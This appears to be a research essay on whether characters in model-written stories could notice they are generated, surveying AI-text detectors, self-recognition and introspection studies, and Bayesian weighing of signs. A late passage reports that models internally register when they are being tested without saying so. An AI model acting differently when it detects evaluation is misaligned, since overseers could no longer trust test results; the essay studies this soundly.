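Dubois and colleagues give no AUROC for plain sampling at temperature 1, but it probably lies between their figures for 0.9 and 1.1. The closest setting they report is top-k with k = 1,000, which removes only rare tokens, and Binoculars did little better than guessing on that text. A reader who knew the temperature was 1.1 could reverse the score, but a story rarely includes its sampling settings.

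DetectGPT's results don't fit this pattern. Mitchell and colleagues say they sampled at temperature 1 from the model's raw probabilities, yet average surprise had an AUROC of 0.83 on their news articles, which means machine text was usually less surprising than human text. Dubois and colleagues found the opposite at temperature 1, with a perplexity of 38.1 for machine text. So did Cao and colleagues, who included some models of the same generation as Mitchell's.

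Fast-DetectGPT raises a similar question. Bao and colleagues report scores of around 0 for human text and around 3 for machine text, but if a model scores its own untruncated temperature-1 samples, the average has to be 0. The sampling software may have removed unlikely tokens by default, which could explain both results. When Mitchell and colleagues deliberately kept only the top 40 tokens, the 0.83 rose only to 0.87, as might be expected if a similar limit was already in place. If so, these detectors were partly measuring the effect of the decoder's truncation.

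Detectors usually work better on longer texts. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proves that the chance of a large gap between a text's surprise and its expected value shrinks exponentially with length. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars detects more machine text as passages get longer. DetectGPT is an exception on very long passages, probably because T5 fills gaps less reliably when there are more than about 20 at once.

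### Text the model knows by heart

Famous human texts can score as machine-made on these tests. Mudireddy and colleagues ran passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* through Llama 3.1 8B, and the surprise of both was several standard deviations below the entropy. The entropy of the *Alice* passage was only 0.11 bits per token, which means the model had memorised it.

A memorized passage has lower surprisal than the model's entropy predicts because the model is slightly less sure of each token than it should be. If it gives the correct next token a probability of 99% every time, its entropy is at least 0.08 bits per token, but the surprisal of the correct text is only 0.014 bits per token. Low-temperature sampling also pushes surprisal below entropy. If the model recited the passage at temperature 1, it would probably make a mistake within about a hundred tokens, so a long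 perfect quotation is better evidence of copied text than of sampling at that temperature.

Binoculars has the same weakness. Hans and colleagues tested it on eleven famous texts, and three scored on the machine side of the threshold, with the US Constitution lowest at 0.76. Koike and colleagues explain this by proving that the best statistic for detecting machine text is also the best one for detecting whether a text was in the training data, because training raises the probability of both. When they ranked existing methods on the two tasks, the rankings largely agreed, and Binoculars came first on both.

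Anyone scoring a transcript of a story in which someone recites a psalm or reads out a well-known letter should remove the quotation first. The psalm will be highly predictable to a model whoever wrote the rest of the story, so its low surprise gives a character no reason to suspect a machine.

### False alarms

If a detector flags 90% of machine text and 1% of human text, a flag multiplies the odds that a text is machine-written by 90, which is 6.5 bits of evidence. The absence of a flag is 3.3 bits of evidence against it. Published false-alarm rates vary widely, depending mostly on whose writing the researchers tested.

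Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text in news, creative writing and student essays, while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human text. It correctly classified 99.67% of essays by people learning English, so it wrongly flagged about one in 300. If the threshold was the same, that is about thirty times the false alarm rate in the main test. Hans and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which commercial detectors flagged 48% to 76% of English-exam essays by non-native speakers. The table generously assumes that those detectors caught all machine text.

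| Detector and human text tested | Machine text caught | Human text flagged | Evidence from a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars: news, stories, student essays | 90% | 0.01% | 13.1 bits |
| Binoculars: essays by learners of English | 90% (assumed) | 0.33% | 8.1 bits |
| Fast-DetectGPT: ChatGPT text against human text | 80% | 1% | 6.3 bits |
| Commercial detectors, 2023: exam essays by non-native speakers | 100% (assumed) | 48–76% | 0.4–1.1 bits |

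These figures date from 2023 and 2024 and are based on machine text from models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. Even a current false-alarm rate would mean little unless the sampling settings of the text the detector is meant to catch were also known.

A user could give a character a detector's result by writing it into the story. Suppose the postman brings the landlady a report that a detector with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate has flagged the last chapter. If she starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 that a machine is writing, the flag raises the probability to about 8%, assuming the user really ran the detector. If the model sampled the report along with the rest of the chapter, nobody ran a detector, and the 90-to-1 ratio between the two rates is fictional.

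## Whether the model can read the signs

A sign can affect the landlady's words only if two things happen. First, the model that predicts her lines has to register the sign, meaning that reading it changes the model's internal state. Then that change has to affect what she says, a step called the readout. Researchers have tested both steps, mostly on short texts and post-trained models, and found that models register much more than their output shows.

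### A model's uncertainty about its own text

The best evidence that a model registers these signs is the drop in entropy that Asvin G. and Lindsey measured when post-trained models read their own text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.03 bits per token on its own chat answers and 2.5 bits on ordinary web pages. Much of that difference probably has nothing to do with authorship, because chat answers are easier to predict than web pages.

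Their comparison with other models' answers to the same questions avoids this problem. They presented each answer as the assistant's turn in a chat, as the user's turn, and as plain text. In all three formats, entropy was lowest on the model's own answers, and placing those answers in the assistant's turn lowered it further. For models with about 70 billion parameters, entropy was roughly 0.14 to 0.58 bits per token lower on a model's own text than on other models' text.

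To find out when the gap appears, they used a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, whose developer publishes a copy from every stage of training. The base model had no gap. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was less uncertain on its own text than on other models' text in the assistant's turn, but more uncertain in the other two formats. After preference optimisation, it was less uncertain on its own text in all three formats, and reinforcement learning widened the gap. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation both use a fixed set of answers, so a model doesn't have to practise on its own output to acquire the gap.

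A story that a chatbot writes on request sits in the assistant's turn, where the effect is strongest. The sign there is that the text is easy for the model to continue, which is an odd thing for a character to act on. A landlady in a Victorian story could remark on a phone in her parlour, but a predictable paragraph gives her nothing to remark on. Lower entropy also leaves less probability for unusual lines, and "Who is writing this?" is an unusual line in most stories. The effect may therefore make such remarks rarer, though these experiments didn't count them.

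### An internal record of surprise

Blunders, by contrast, register in the model as surprise. Asvin G. and Lindsey sorted Llama's internal states by how surprising the latest token had been, and the states fell along an ordered curve in both the base and the post-trained model. Pushing the internal state towards the high-surprise end made the model less certain about the next token, and pushing it towards the low end made the model more certain. Pushing along the matching curve for entropy did almost nothing. So the model keeps a record of how surprising the latest token was, and that record affects what it predicts next.

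They also measured this in unmodified models. They took a context, appended one token, and recorded the entropy before (H) and after (H′). Repeating this with tokens from the most probable to the very improbable gave an approximately straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

where S is the surprise of the appended token. The difference S − H is surprise minus entropy, which some detectors add up over a whole passage. The slope a was about the same for the base model on web text, the post-trained model on web text, and the post-trained model in a chat. The constant β was near zero on web text and strongly negative in the chat, so there the model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

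The table applies the formula to the postman's sentence, where the entropy before the last word is 1.46 bits. The slope of 0.3 and the constants of 0 and −0.4 are invented.

| Word drawn (all numbers invented) | Surprise | Entropy afterwards, plain text | Entropy afterwards, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| box | 0.7 bits | 1.2 bits | 0.7 bits |
| slot | 2.0 bits | 1.6 bits | 1.0 bits |
| bag | 3.1 bits | 1.9 bits | 1.4 bits |
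| soup | 5.1 bits | 2.5 bits | 2.0 bits |

After "soup" the model is less sure what comes next in either format, which leaves more room for an unusual line from the landlady. (In the chat setting, Asvin G. and Lindsey appended the token only at the very start of an answer, so the constant may be different in the middle of a story.)

Surprise doesn't identify the writer, because it would have been the same 5.1 bits if the user had typed "soup". But the model's internal states do contain some information about authorship. When Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the assistant's turns in a conversation with another model's, the curves for surprise and entropy moved to nearly unrelated directions, even though the format was the same. It isn't clear whether the model uses this difference when asked who wrote the text.

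### Disowning a word

Models can sometimes identify words in their answers that someone else inserted. A user can insert words with a prefill, by writing the opening of the assistant's answer and letting the model continue. An unlikely word drawn by sampling resembles a prefilled word, because the model gave both a low probability.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey asked Claude models which word came to mind when they read a sentence, replaced the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it. The models typically called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's state while it read the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word more often, and made up a reason why it had come to mind. So the model seems to compare the word with what it had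 been about to say.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar comparison in Llama. They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the opening of its answer, and asked it at the end whether they had. One prompt asked it to think of a food, and the prefill began "Haggis is". Across five such topics, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99%. A post-trained model has usually chosen a topic before its first word, and Llama stored that choice in its internal state at the user's question. When the researchers overwrote this state with the one from a question about the prefilled topic, such as haggis, the probability fell below 1% for four of the five topics and to 16% for the other.

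Asvin G. and Lindsey split the overwritten information into a part along the surprise and entropy directions and a remainder. Overwriting only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while overwriting only the remainder reproduced the whole effect, so the verdict didn't depend on the record of surprise. The model's internal state could therefore react strongly to a word while the character says nothing about it, because her answer relies on other information.

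The reasons a model gives for its verdict are not reliable either. In one transcript with a prefilled opening about the colour blue, the model explained its correct verdict by saying that the first sentence was a bit more poetic than its usual tone. The overwriting experiments suggest that the verdict depends more on the planned topic than on the tone.

In all these tests someone asked a pointed question. Lindsey also planted concepts in a model's internal state without changing the text. When told about the set-up, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept. When the question was just "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected anything. A character such as a landlady gets no explanation unless the user writes one into the story, and that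 explanation may itself prompt her remark.

### Registering the difference and answering wrongly

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested, on the same texts, whether models register the difference between human and AI writing and whether they can report it. The texts came from three German collections, each with human texts and AI counterparts: chat messages that students wrote for the study, cut to 25 words; articles from a local newspaper; and summaries of textbook chapters. Six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, read each text and had to answer "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI). To measure what the models had registered, Laubrock trained a probe on each one, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state.

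The table converts Laubrock's sensitivity scores into AUROC, where a score below 0.5 is a backwards ranking.

| Collection | Probe (median) | Answers of base models | Answers of post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 0.83 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.28–0.58 |
| Newspaper | 0.97 | 0.40–0.66 | 0.24–0.52 |
| Textbook summaries | over 0.99 | 0.47–0.88 | 0.36–0.68 |

The ranking is backwards in that the models often gave higher odds to "KI" (AI) over "Mensch" (human) for the human texts than for the machine texts. Their actual answers hardly varied, and in 23 of the 36 combinations of model and collection, the model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts.

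Classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, which makes the probes' success less impressive. The signs were plain in the text and still present in the models' internal states, but the models used them wrongly in their answers. On the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI. But the AI messages in that collection, which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written to sound like a group chat, used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages.

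The two models that wrote the messages rarely recognised them either. In a pilot with five versions of the prompt, GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Their confidence ratings were more informative, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.73 for GPT-5.4 and 0.69 to 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's answers alone therefore understated what it could detect.

Post-training made the ranking worse in 14 of 18 comparisons with the same prompt. To locate the change, Laubrock swapped internal states between base and fine-tuned versions of two models. From the middle of the network onwards, swapping the states at the text had no effect, but swapping those at the question and answer cue after the text transferred the change. So fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model uses the text when processing the question.

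It may have done so because the training data contains no examples of the task. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of two models and found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement is true, but none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. Fine-tuning had repaired those models' judgments of negated statements, such as the claim that a certain city is not in China.

Laubrock then added the missing examples by training the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 judgments of German news texts, with either correct or random labels.

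| Texts judged afterwards | Random labels (AUROC) | Correct labels (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news collection | 0.54 | over 0.99 |
| Local newspaper | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Chat messages | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Fine-tuning on two thousand labels made the model good at judging news and textbook summaries but worse than chance on the chats, because the features that mark AI text in news mark human text in chats. A probe trained on the base model's internal representations of news also tended to rate human chats as more likely to be AI-written than AI chats, and its scores on individual chats correlated with the fine-tuned model's answers (rank correlation 0.68). A model that learned the signs of machine writing from articles about chatbot essays could make the same mistake when judging a novel.

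Putting sixteen labelled examples in the prompt also improved the answers in 8 of 11 tests on the chats, while two examples made almost no difference. But the post-trained models still ranked the texts worse than their base versions did.

The models also handled prior odds badly. Laubrock told them what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should add 4 bits to the log odds of "KI" for every text. Base models added 0.3 to 2 bits. Five of the six post-trained models added 5.3 to 15.8 bits, although the amount depended on the wording. If a newspaper in the story reports that most novels are now machine-made, a character generated by such a model may become much more confident that its own story is machine-made than the report justifies.

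### Why the experiments disagree

Some researchers report that models recognise their own text well, and others that they can't do it at all. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (*LLM Self-Recognition*, 2026) trained a linear classifier on models' internal activity. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (*Cognitive Surgery*, 2025) and Ackerman and Panickssery (*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, 2025) asked 8-billion-parameter models about one text at a time. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Know Thyself?*, 2025) asked ten chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, about texts the ten had written.

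| Experiment | Task | What gave the verdict | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ardoin and colleagues | Own or human news summary, one or two sentences | Classifier on internal activity | AUROC 0.99–1.00 | 0.5 |
| Ackerman and Panickssery | Own or human text | Model's probability of "yes" | 52–66% right | 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Own text or another writer's | Model's answer | 39–49% right | 50% |
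| Bai and colleagues | Own text or another chatbot's, 100 words | Model's answer | 82% right | 90% (always "no") |
| Bai and colleagues | Own text or another chatbot's, 500 words | Model's answer | 72% right | 90% (always "no") |
| Bai and colleagues | Name the writer from a list of ten | Model's answer | 10–11% right | 10% |

The studies disagree mostly because some take the verdict from a classifier and others from the model's own answers. Ardoin and colleagues call their result self-recognition, but a classifier trained on thousands of labelled summaries did the recognising. Its success agrees with the results of Laubrock's probes. Zhou and colleagues also found separable internal states alongside poor answers. They then added a step that compares a text's internal state with stored examples and edits the state to produce the matching answer. This raised accuracy to 66–88%. They think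 the information is lost at the very end, when the model turns its internal state into word probabilities. Laubrock's swaps located the problem much earlier, but they tested a different question on different texts.

The results also depend on how the test is scored. Ackerman and Panickssery counted a success when the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human one, so a model that always answers "no" can still do well. Bai and colleagues report yes-or-no accuracy, which also depends on how willing the model is to claim a text as its own, and most of the ten models rarely claimed any. GPT-5 reasoned that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea".

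Telling chatbots apart is also harder than telling a chatbot from a person, since post-training gives chatbots many of the same habits. When Ackerman and Panickssery showed Llama two texts side by side, it could pick its own over a human's. It could also pick its own over other chatbots', but mostly because its texts were longer, and this ability largely vanished when the lengths were made equal. The ten chatbots in *Know Thyself?* seem to have guessed by reputation. They attributed 94% of the short texts and 98% of the long ones to the GPT and Claude families, which had written 40%. GPT-5 once ruled itself out on the grounds that "OpenAI's gpt-5 isn't released yet", a mistake that probably comes from its knowledge cutoff.

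The ten chatbots did worse at 500 words than at 100, although more text should help a reader who weighs evidence correctly. The linear classifier needed only a sentence or two. So the chatbots aren't limited by a lack of evidence, and a character 50,000 words into a transcript may be no better at reading the signs than one on the first page.

The prompt can completely change the result. Ackerman and Panickssery included the source article and the writing instructions, so the model could consider what it would have written. In experiments by Ardoin and colleagues, leaving out the article lowered the AUROC of a perplexity score from at least 0.97 to between 0.32 and 0.52. In Laubrock's tests, the OLMo 2 base model labeled 89% of the chat messages as AI when the options were in one order and none when they were in the other.

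A model can also notice a difference and misinterpret it. In the side-by-side test, Llama's base version used length as a clue but attributed the longer text to another source, although its own texts were longer. The chat version correctly associated longer text with itself, presumably because it had learned in post-training what its answers look like. Neither version made much use of perplexity, which was lower for Llama's own text in as many as 99% of the pairs in one collection.

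Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction in the chat model's internal state that corresponds to claiming authorship. They could make the model claim or deny writing almost any text by pushing its state along this direction. The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. If the same holds for fiction, a model might well deny writing a murder scene it has just written.

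### Asking a pirate

Characters in a story speak in voices other than the assistant's, and the voice affects how uncertain a model is about the text it reads. Asvin G. and Lindsey instructed five models to be pirates, then scientists, and each model was still least uncertain on its own text. They also had one model write in eight personas and read the results in all eight. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, was lower when the writing and reading personas matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant.

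Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, then asked the personas directly whether they had written a text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of thirty news articles as each of 22 personas, among them a librarian, a dragon and Shakespeare. Each persona, and the plain assistant, read the summaries and answered whether "Me" or someone else had written them.

The persona that wrote a set of summaries gave them a higher probability of "Me" than any other persona did, 78% on average. The assistant gave its own summaries 85% to 88%, the librarian's 89% and the pirate's 5%. It also claimed summaries by the base model, so "Me" seems to mean something closer to "I could have written this". Claims between the more colourful personas were uneven. The pirate gave the dragon's summaries 97%, while the dragon gave the pirate's only 30%.

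Asvin G. looked for a rule that would predict these claims and found a simple one for the assistant. The more uncertain it was on a persona's text compared with the persona itself, the less likely it was to claim the text. That rule failed for the pirate and the dragon, whose claims depended on how much less uncertain they were than the assistant on the same text. Among 23 candidate baselines for this comparison, the assistant ranked in the top three for seven of the eight most distinctive personas. The pirate therefore seems to judge whether a text sounds more like a pirate than like the assistant, which is why it claims a dragon's summary.

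Low uncertainty alone doesn't make the assistant claim a text as its own. It was very certain when it read famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, but it denied having written them. The words before a text also affect its answer. When Asvin G. pushed the model's state towards low entropy during the instructions before a human summary, the probability of "Me" rose from 16% to 71%. The same push on the summary itself never produced a claim. So a character's judgment of who wrote a letter may depend on the pages before it, whoever wrote the letter.

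A voice also stops being surprising fairly quickly. In another test, the model answered a question about the stars as a pirate captain, a noir detective or a drill sergeant, and then read the answer under the ordinary assistant prompt. Average surprise over the first twenty tokens was two to three times higher than under the matching prompt, but the gap had shrunk considerably by token 80. If a transcript switches from the user's own paragraphs to the model's, a character who speaks a page later may come after the point where the change was easiest to detect.

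The pirate is the closest any of these experiments comes to a character in a story, but the resemblance is limited. An instruction gave him his role, and the text he was asked to judge was a news summary from outside his world. A landlady in a story who suspects that she is being generated has to judge the text she appears in, usually without being asked.

### Base models and the anecdotes

Most of the reported remarks come from base models, such as GPT-3 and the GPT-4 base model, but the laboratory effects were missing in the base models tested. Asvin G. and Lindsey found no drop in entropy on a base model's own text. In tests by Ackerman and Panickssery, the base version of Llama judged single texts correctly about 50% of the time. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, base models reported a planted concept no more often when one was present than when none was.

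These results count against the idea that a base model recognises its own writing, but the best anecdotes can be explained without it. The Victorian characters reacted to a phone, which any reader could notice was out of place. Base models do register surprise, and the slope that links surprise to later uncertainty is about as steep in a base model as in a post-trained one. A base model also has no habit of answering as an assistant, so a shaken narrator or a frightened niece can say what such people say in books. This is enough to explain remarks after a blunder, but it doesn't support Janus's broader claim that larger models become aware of generating text even when nothing has gone wrong.

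The broader claim could still hold for larger models. The entropy gap in post-trained models grew with size, and the open base models in these experiments may be much smaller than the GPT-4 base model. But Janus's reports from that model involved choosing which branches to keep. Without a count of the rejected branches, the reports can't outweigh a null result from smaller models, though that result isn't enough to dismiss them either.

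None of the experiments tests a character inside a story. A direct test would start with, say, twenty unpublished human stories that contain no simulations or dreams. A base model would write its own middle chapter for each story at temperature 1, with no one choosing among the results. The experimenter would cut the human and machine versions at the same point in the plot, add a new line that opens with a character's name and a quotation mark, and sample 200 continuations from each. If the characters in the machine versions were more likely to remark that they were being written, that would mean they had noticed something. If they were not, a probe on the same passages would show whether the model had failed to register the difference or had registered it and left it out of the dialogue.

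The test would need many samples. If 0.5% of the lines after the human chapters contained such a remark (an invented rate), the 4,000 lines would yield about 20. Finding 40 after the machine chapters would probably indicate a real effect, but 25 could easily be luck. Repeating the test with chapters from a second model would show whether the landlady responds to machine-sampled text in general or only to text from the model that supplies her lines.

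## What the signs together could justify

Suppose someone finds an unsigned three-page story among a friend's files. In it, the landlady complains nine times in a row that the soup is cold. Uncle Edwin's eyes are blue at first and green later. The lodger's name is Elias, and the kitchen smells of salt and old paper. The story is set in the present, but the latest news it mentions is three years old. The person who found it believes that about one in a thousand such files is machine-sampled and, using Bayes' rule, multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for each sign.

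| Sign (all numbers invented) | Likelihood ratio for a machine | Bits | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sign | | | 1 to 1,000 |
| Loop | 200 to 1 | 7.6 | 1 to 5 |
| Contradiction | 2 to 1 | 1.0 | 1 to 2.5 |
| Style | 20 to 1 | 4.3 | 8 to 1 |
| Date horizon | 1.5 to 1 | 0.6 | 12 to 1 |

Odds of 12 to 1 equal a probability of 92%. The loop contributes more than half of the bits of evidence, so its likelihood ratio is the most important one to check. The ratio of 200 is roughly what Holtzman and colleagues' counts imply for greedy decoding, which hardly anyone uses for fiction. If only one machine-written story in ten came from greedy decoding and the rest from plain sampling at temperature 1, the ratio would be about 27, and the probability would fall from 92% to 62%.

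### When two signs share a cause

The ratios can be multiplied only if each one measures what a sign adds to the signs before it. Suppose the salt, the old paper and the name Elias appear together in 40% of machine stories and 2% of human ones, which gives the 20 to 1. Many human stories that repeat a sentence nine times are bedtime stories, which also rely on stock names and scenery, so perhaps 15% of human stories with such a loop have this style, compared with perhaps 60% of machine stories with one. The style then multiplies the odds by only 4, not 20, so the final odds are 2.4 to 1 and the probability is 71%.

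A shared cause can also make the evidence stronger. A low temperature makes a model more likely both to loop and to fall back on its favourite phrases. If that were the only connection, and human stories with a loop still had the style 2% of the time, the style would multiply the odds by 30 and raise the probability to 95%. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) gives a forensic example in which six DNA markers bear on whether a sample came from someone of Samoan origin. Multiplying the six separate ratios gives less than 200 to 1, but the exact calculation gives 302 to 1, because differences between subpopulations link the markers.

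Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the effect of dependence exactly for a simple case in which a source makes three reports that agree, each with a 65% chance of being right. If the reports err independently, they count as three. At a correlation of 0.3 they count as 1.70 independent reports, at 0.6 as 1.27, and at 1 as one. The likelihood ratio is 6.4 to 1 if the reports are independent and 1.9 to 1 if they are perfectly correlated.

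They then gave four commercial models nearly 3,000 such problems and told them how dependent the reports were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which could reason before answering, weighed the reports almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning turned off, treated three agreeing reports as 2.6 independent ones when the right figure was 1.7. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, treated them as less than one independent report. Telling the models to count each source only once made every model except Luna less accurate when the reports were independent, because the models discarded good evidence.

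The landlady is worse off than any of these models because nobody tells her how the loop and the style are related. Her line also usually comes without prior reasoning. It is unclear whether that matters, because the two models that did well were also the more capable ones.

The error grows with the length of the text. In *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) studied a method that adds up evidence word by word to test whether a particular person wrote a text. On its scale, a score of 4 means 10,000 to 1. Many raw scores were between 50 and 100, and one was above 3,300. They attribute the high scores to repetition, because the fifth use of a pattern is less informative than the first. One of their corrections multiplies the score by the share of words that occur only once in the text. It beat the usual correction,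 which needs training data from similar cases, in about 45% of tests. Likewise, the nine copies of a sentence about salt in the landlady's story should count as one sign of the habit.

The ratios also assume that the signs are genuine. Suppose loops occur in 2% of machine stories and 0.01% of human ones, which gives the ratio of 200 to 1. If people have also pasted loops as a joke into one in a thousand stories of each kind, the ratio falls to 19 to 1 and the 71% falls to 19%. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, points out that when any item might be false, one strong piece of evidence is worth somewhat less than several weak pieces with the same combined strength. A verdict that depends mostly on one loop is therefore fragile.

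### The starting odds

The same three pages support different verdicts depending on where the reader found them.

| Odds before any sign (invented) | Probability of a machine, signs independent | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 100 | 99% | 96% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 92% | 71% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 55% | 19% |
| 1 to 100,000 | 11% | 2% |

The first row might fit a folder belonging to someone who plays with story generators, and the last row might fit an archive that stopped accepting work in 2018. With the shared cause taken into account, the signs multiply the odds of machine sampling by 2,400, so a reader who starts with odds below 1 to 2,400 should still think a human author more likely.

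The landlady's starting odds differ from the reader's, because the folder isn't in the context of the model that predicts her lines. If that context contains a user's request for a story, her odds are already high and the loop adds little. If it contains only the opening of a novel, they may be far below 1 to 1,000, since people wrote most of the novels in the training text. A reader who knows that the file came from a story generator should ignore that when judging whether she had grounds.

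### How much each conclusion needs

The calculation so far has tested only the claim that a machine produced the story. Characters also make weaker and stronger claims, and the signs support some of them much better than others.

| Conclusion | Signs that bear on it | What it needs from training |
|---|---|---|
| "Something is wrong with this text" | Loops, contradictions, objects out of their time | How stories normally go |
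| "This is sampled text" | Sudden jumps and odd words that serve no purpose in the plot | That a machine can pick words by chance |
| "It was sampled from a language model" | Long coherent stretches with isolated slips, loops, habits of style | That language models exist, and which faults they have |
| "It was sampled from this model" | In post-trained models, lower uncertainty on their own text | What this model's habits are, and how people use models |
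| "I am a character in it" | A narrator who reports her thoughts, speakers who all sound alike | What fiction is, and which speaker "I" refers to |

Slips are common in all kinds of text, so the first conclusion starts out likely and is easy to justify. A loop, or a dead uncle appearing at breakfast, is enough evidence, and a character from before 1930 could reach this conclusion.

The second conclusion needs evidence of random sampling. A loop is poor evidence of that, because loops are most common under greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. An out-of-place detail, such as a letter in the soup, is better evidence, although a human author might have put it there as a joke.

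The third conclusion depends as much on the coherent parts of the story as on the faults. A much simpler program, one that picks each word at random from the words that followed the previous one in some book, would also produce plenty of odd jumps, but it couldn't keep the details of a funeral and a family quarrel consistent for ten pages. The coherent pages therefore rule out that program, and the faults count against a careful human writer. The character also has to have heard of language models, and she couldn't learn about them in a Victorian kitchen.

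"We are in a simulation" is usually the first conclusion with an idea from film or philosophy attached, so it is weaker than it sounds. In the notes *Situational awareness example*, Chakrabarti asked GPT-4 what experiments Lem's two robots could run to probe their simulation. GPT-4 suggested seven, including creating paradoxes, overloading the computer and reversing time. These would test a simulated physical world, but none involved looking for repeated or contradictory sentences, which would be the evidence if the world consisted of text.

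The fourth conclusion has the least support in the scene. Base models show no sign of recognising their own text. Post-trained models become less uncertain on theirs, but a character can't easily point to that. In the haggis test, Asvin G. and Lindsey could still flip the model's verdict when they overwrote its planned topic only after the answer was complete. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with its plan only when it is about to give a verdict, so a character may never benefit from the comparison if nobody asks.

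If a language model wrote the last ten pages, the model now continuing them probably wrote them too, because most people don't switch models in the middle of a story. But some do. In one of Chakrabarti's sessions, code-davinci-002 wrote part of the robots' story and GPT-4 continued it. A robot in the later part would have been wrong to claim that the current model wrote everything before.

The last conclusion depends on knowing who "I" is. It doesn't depend on the third or fourth, because a character in a human novel is also a character. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) uses an example from the philosopher John Perry, in which a shopper knows that someone with a torn sack of sugar is making a mess but doesn't realise that he is that person. In the same way, the landlady could conclude that a language model invents everyone in the village without realising that it invents her too.

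Šekrst counts a self-report as evidence about a system only if the word "I" refers to that system. When the landlady says "I am a character", "I" refers to her, and the sentence is true. When she says "I am a language model", the sentence is either false of her or a remark by the model in her voice, and the words alone don't show which.

### Being generated and saying so

Even if a text almost certainly came from a machine, its next line is unlikely to mention its origin. Šekrst asked small models about inner life in five formats and counted the continuations in which a speaker claimed to be an AI.

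| Model | Continuations with such a claim |
|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, base model | 0.15% |
| OLMo 2 1B, base model | 1.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B, post-trained, plain text | 5.2% |
| OLMo 2 1B, post-trained, chat format | 33.8% |

A machine generated all of these continuations, so the rate at which a model makes the claim depends far more on training and format than on whether it is true. Across the OLMo 2 base model's training run, 74% of the claims came from a single format, which began "In the story, the chatbot was asked", so the model was mostly supplying lines for a fictional chatbot.

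A model that predicts a character's next line averages over the kinds of document the text could be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives a 90% chance to ordinary sampled text, in which 0.5% of next lines remark on being generated, and a 10% chance to metafiction (fiction about being fiction), in which 30% do. The remark then appears 3.45% of the time, with sampled text contributing 0.45 percentage points and metafiction 3. About 87% of the remarks therefore come from the possibility that a human is writing metafiction, and only 13% from the possibility that the text is sampled.

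Stronger evidence can therefore make the remark rarer. If the chance of sampled text rises to 99%, the remark appears only 0.8% of the time, though 62% of the remarks now result from the evidence. For the same reason, a reader who uses these numbers and sees the remark should lower the probability of sampled text from 90% to 13%.

Chakrabarti's notes hint at the metafiction route, since talk of simulation was relatively easy to produce with characters from niche science fiction, such as Lem's robots. Astral Codex Ten explains the Victorian phone the same way. The character has still noticed the phone, because it prompts her to talk of simulation, but she is responding to a genre.

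Tests of whether models recognise that they are being tested show a similar gap between registering something and saying it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished test questions from ordinary user requests, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet a judge model found no mention of a test in at least 93.9% of the answers to test questions. The strength of the internal signal was only weakly related to whether an answer mentioned a test, with a rank correlation below 0.19. Part of that signal may reflect topic, because the test questions came from benchmarks and the ordinary requests from real chats. Still, a character's silence is only weak evidence that the model has registered nothing.

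### Faulty reasoning and lucky guesses

The landlady's remark about a machine can track the evidence if she would not have made it without the loop. This holds even though her reasoning comes from the same random draws as the soup, and even if she gets from the repeated sentence to a machine by a terrible argument, such as that machines repeat themselves when they are tired. Šekrst similarly requires that a chatbot's report about itself would have been different if its state had been different and the prompt the same. A recording of someone saying that it is raining fails this test, because it plays the same words in sunshine.

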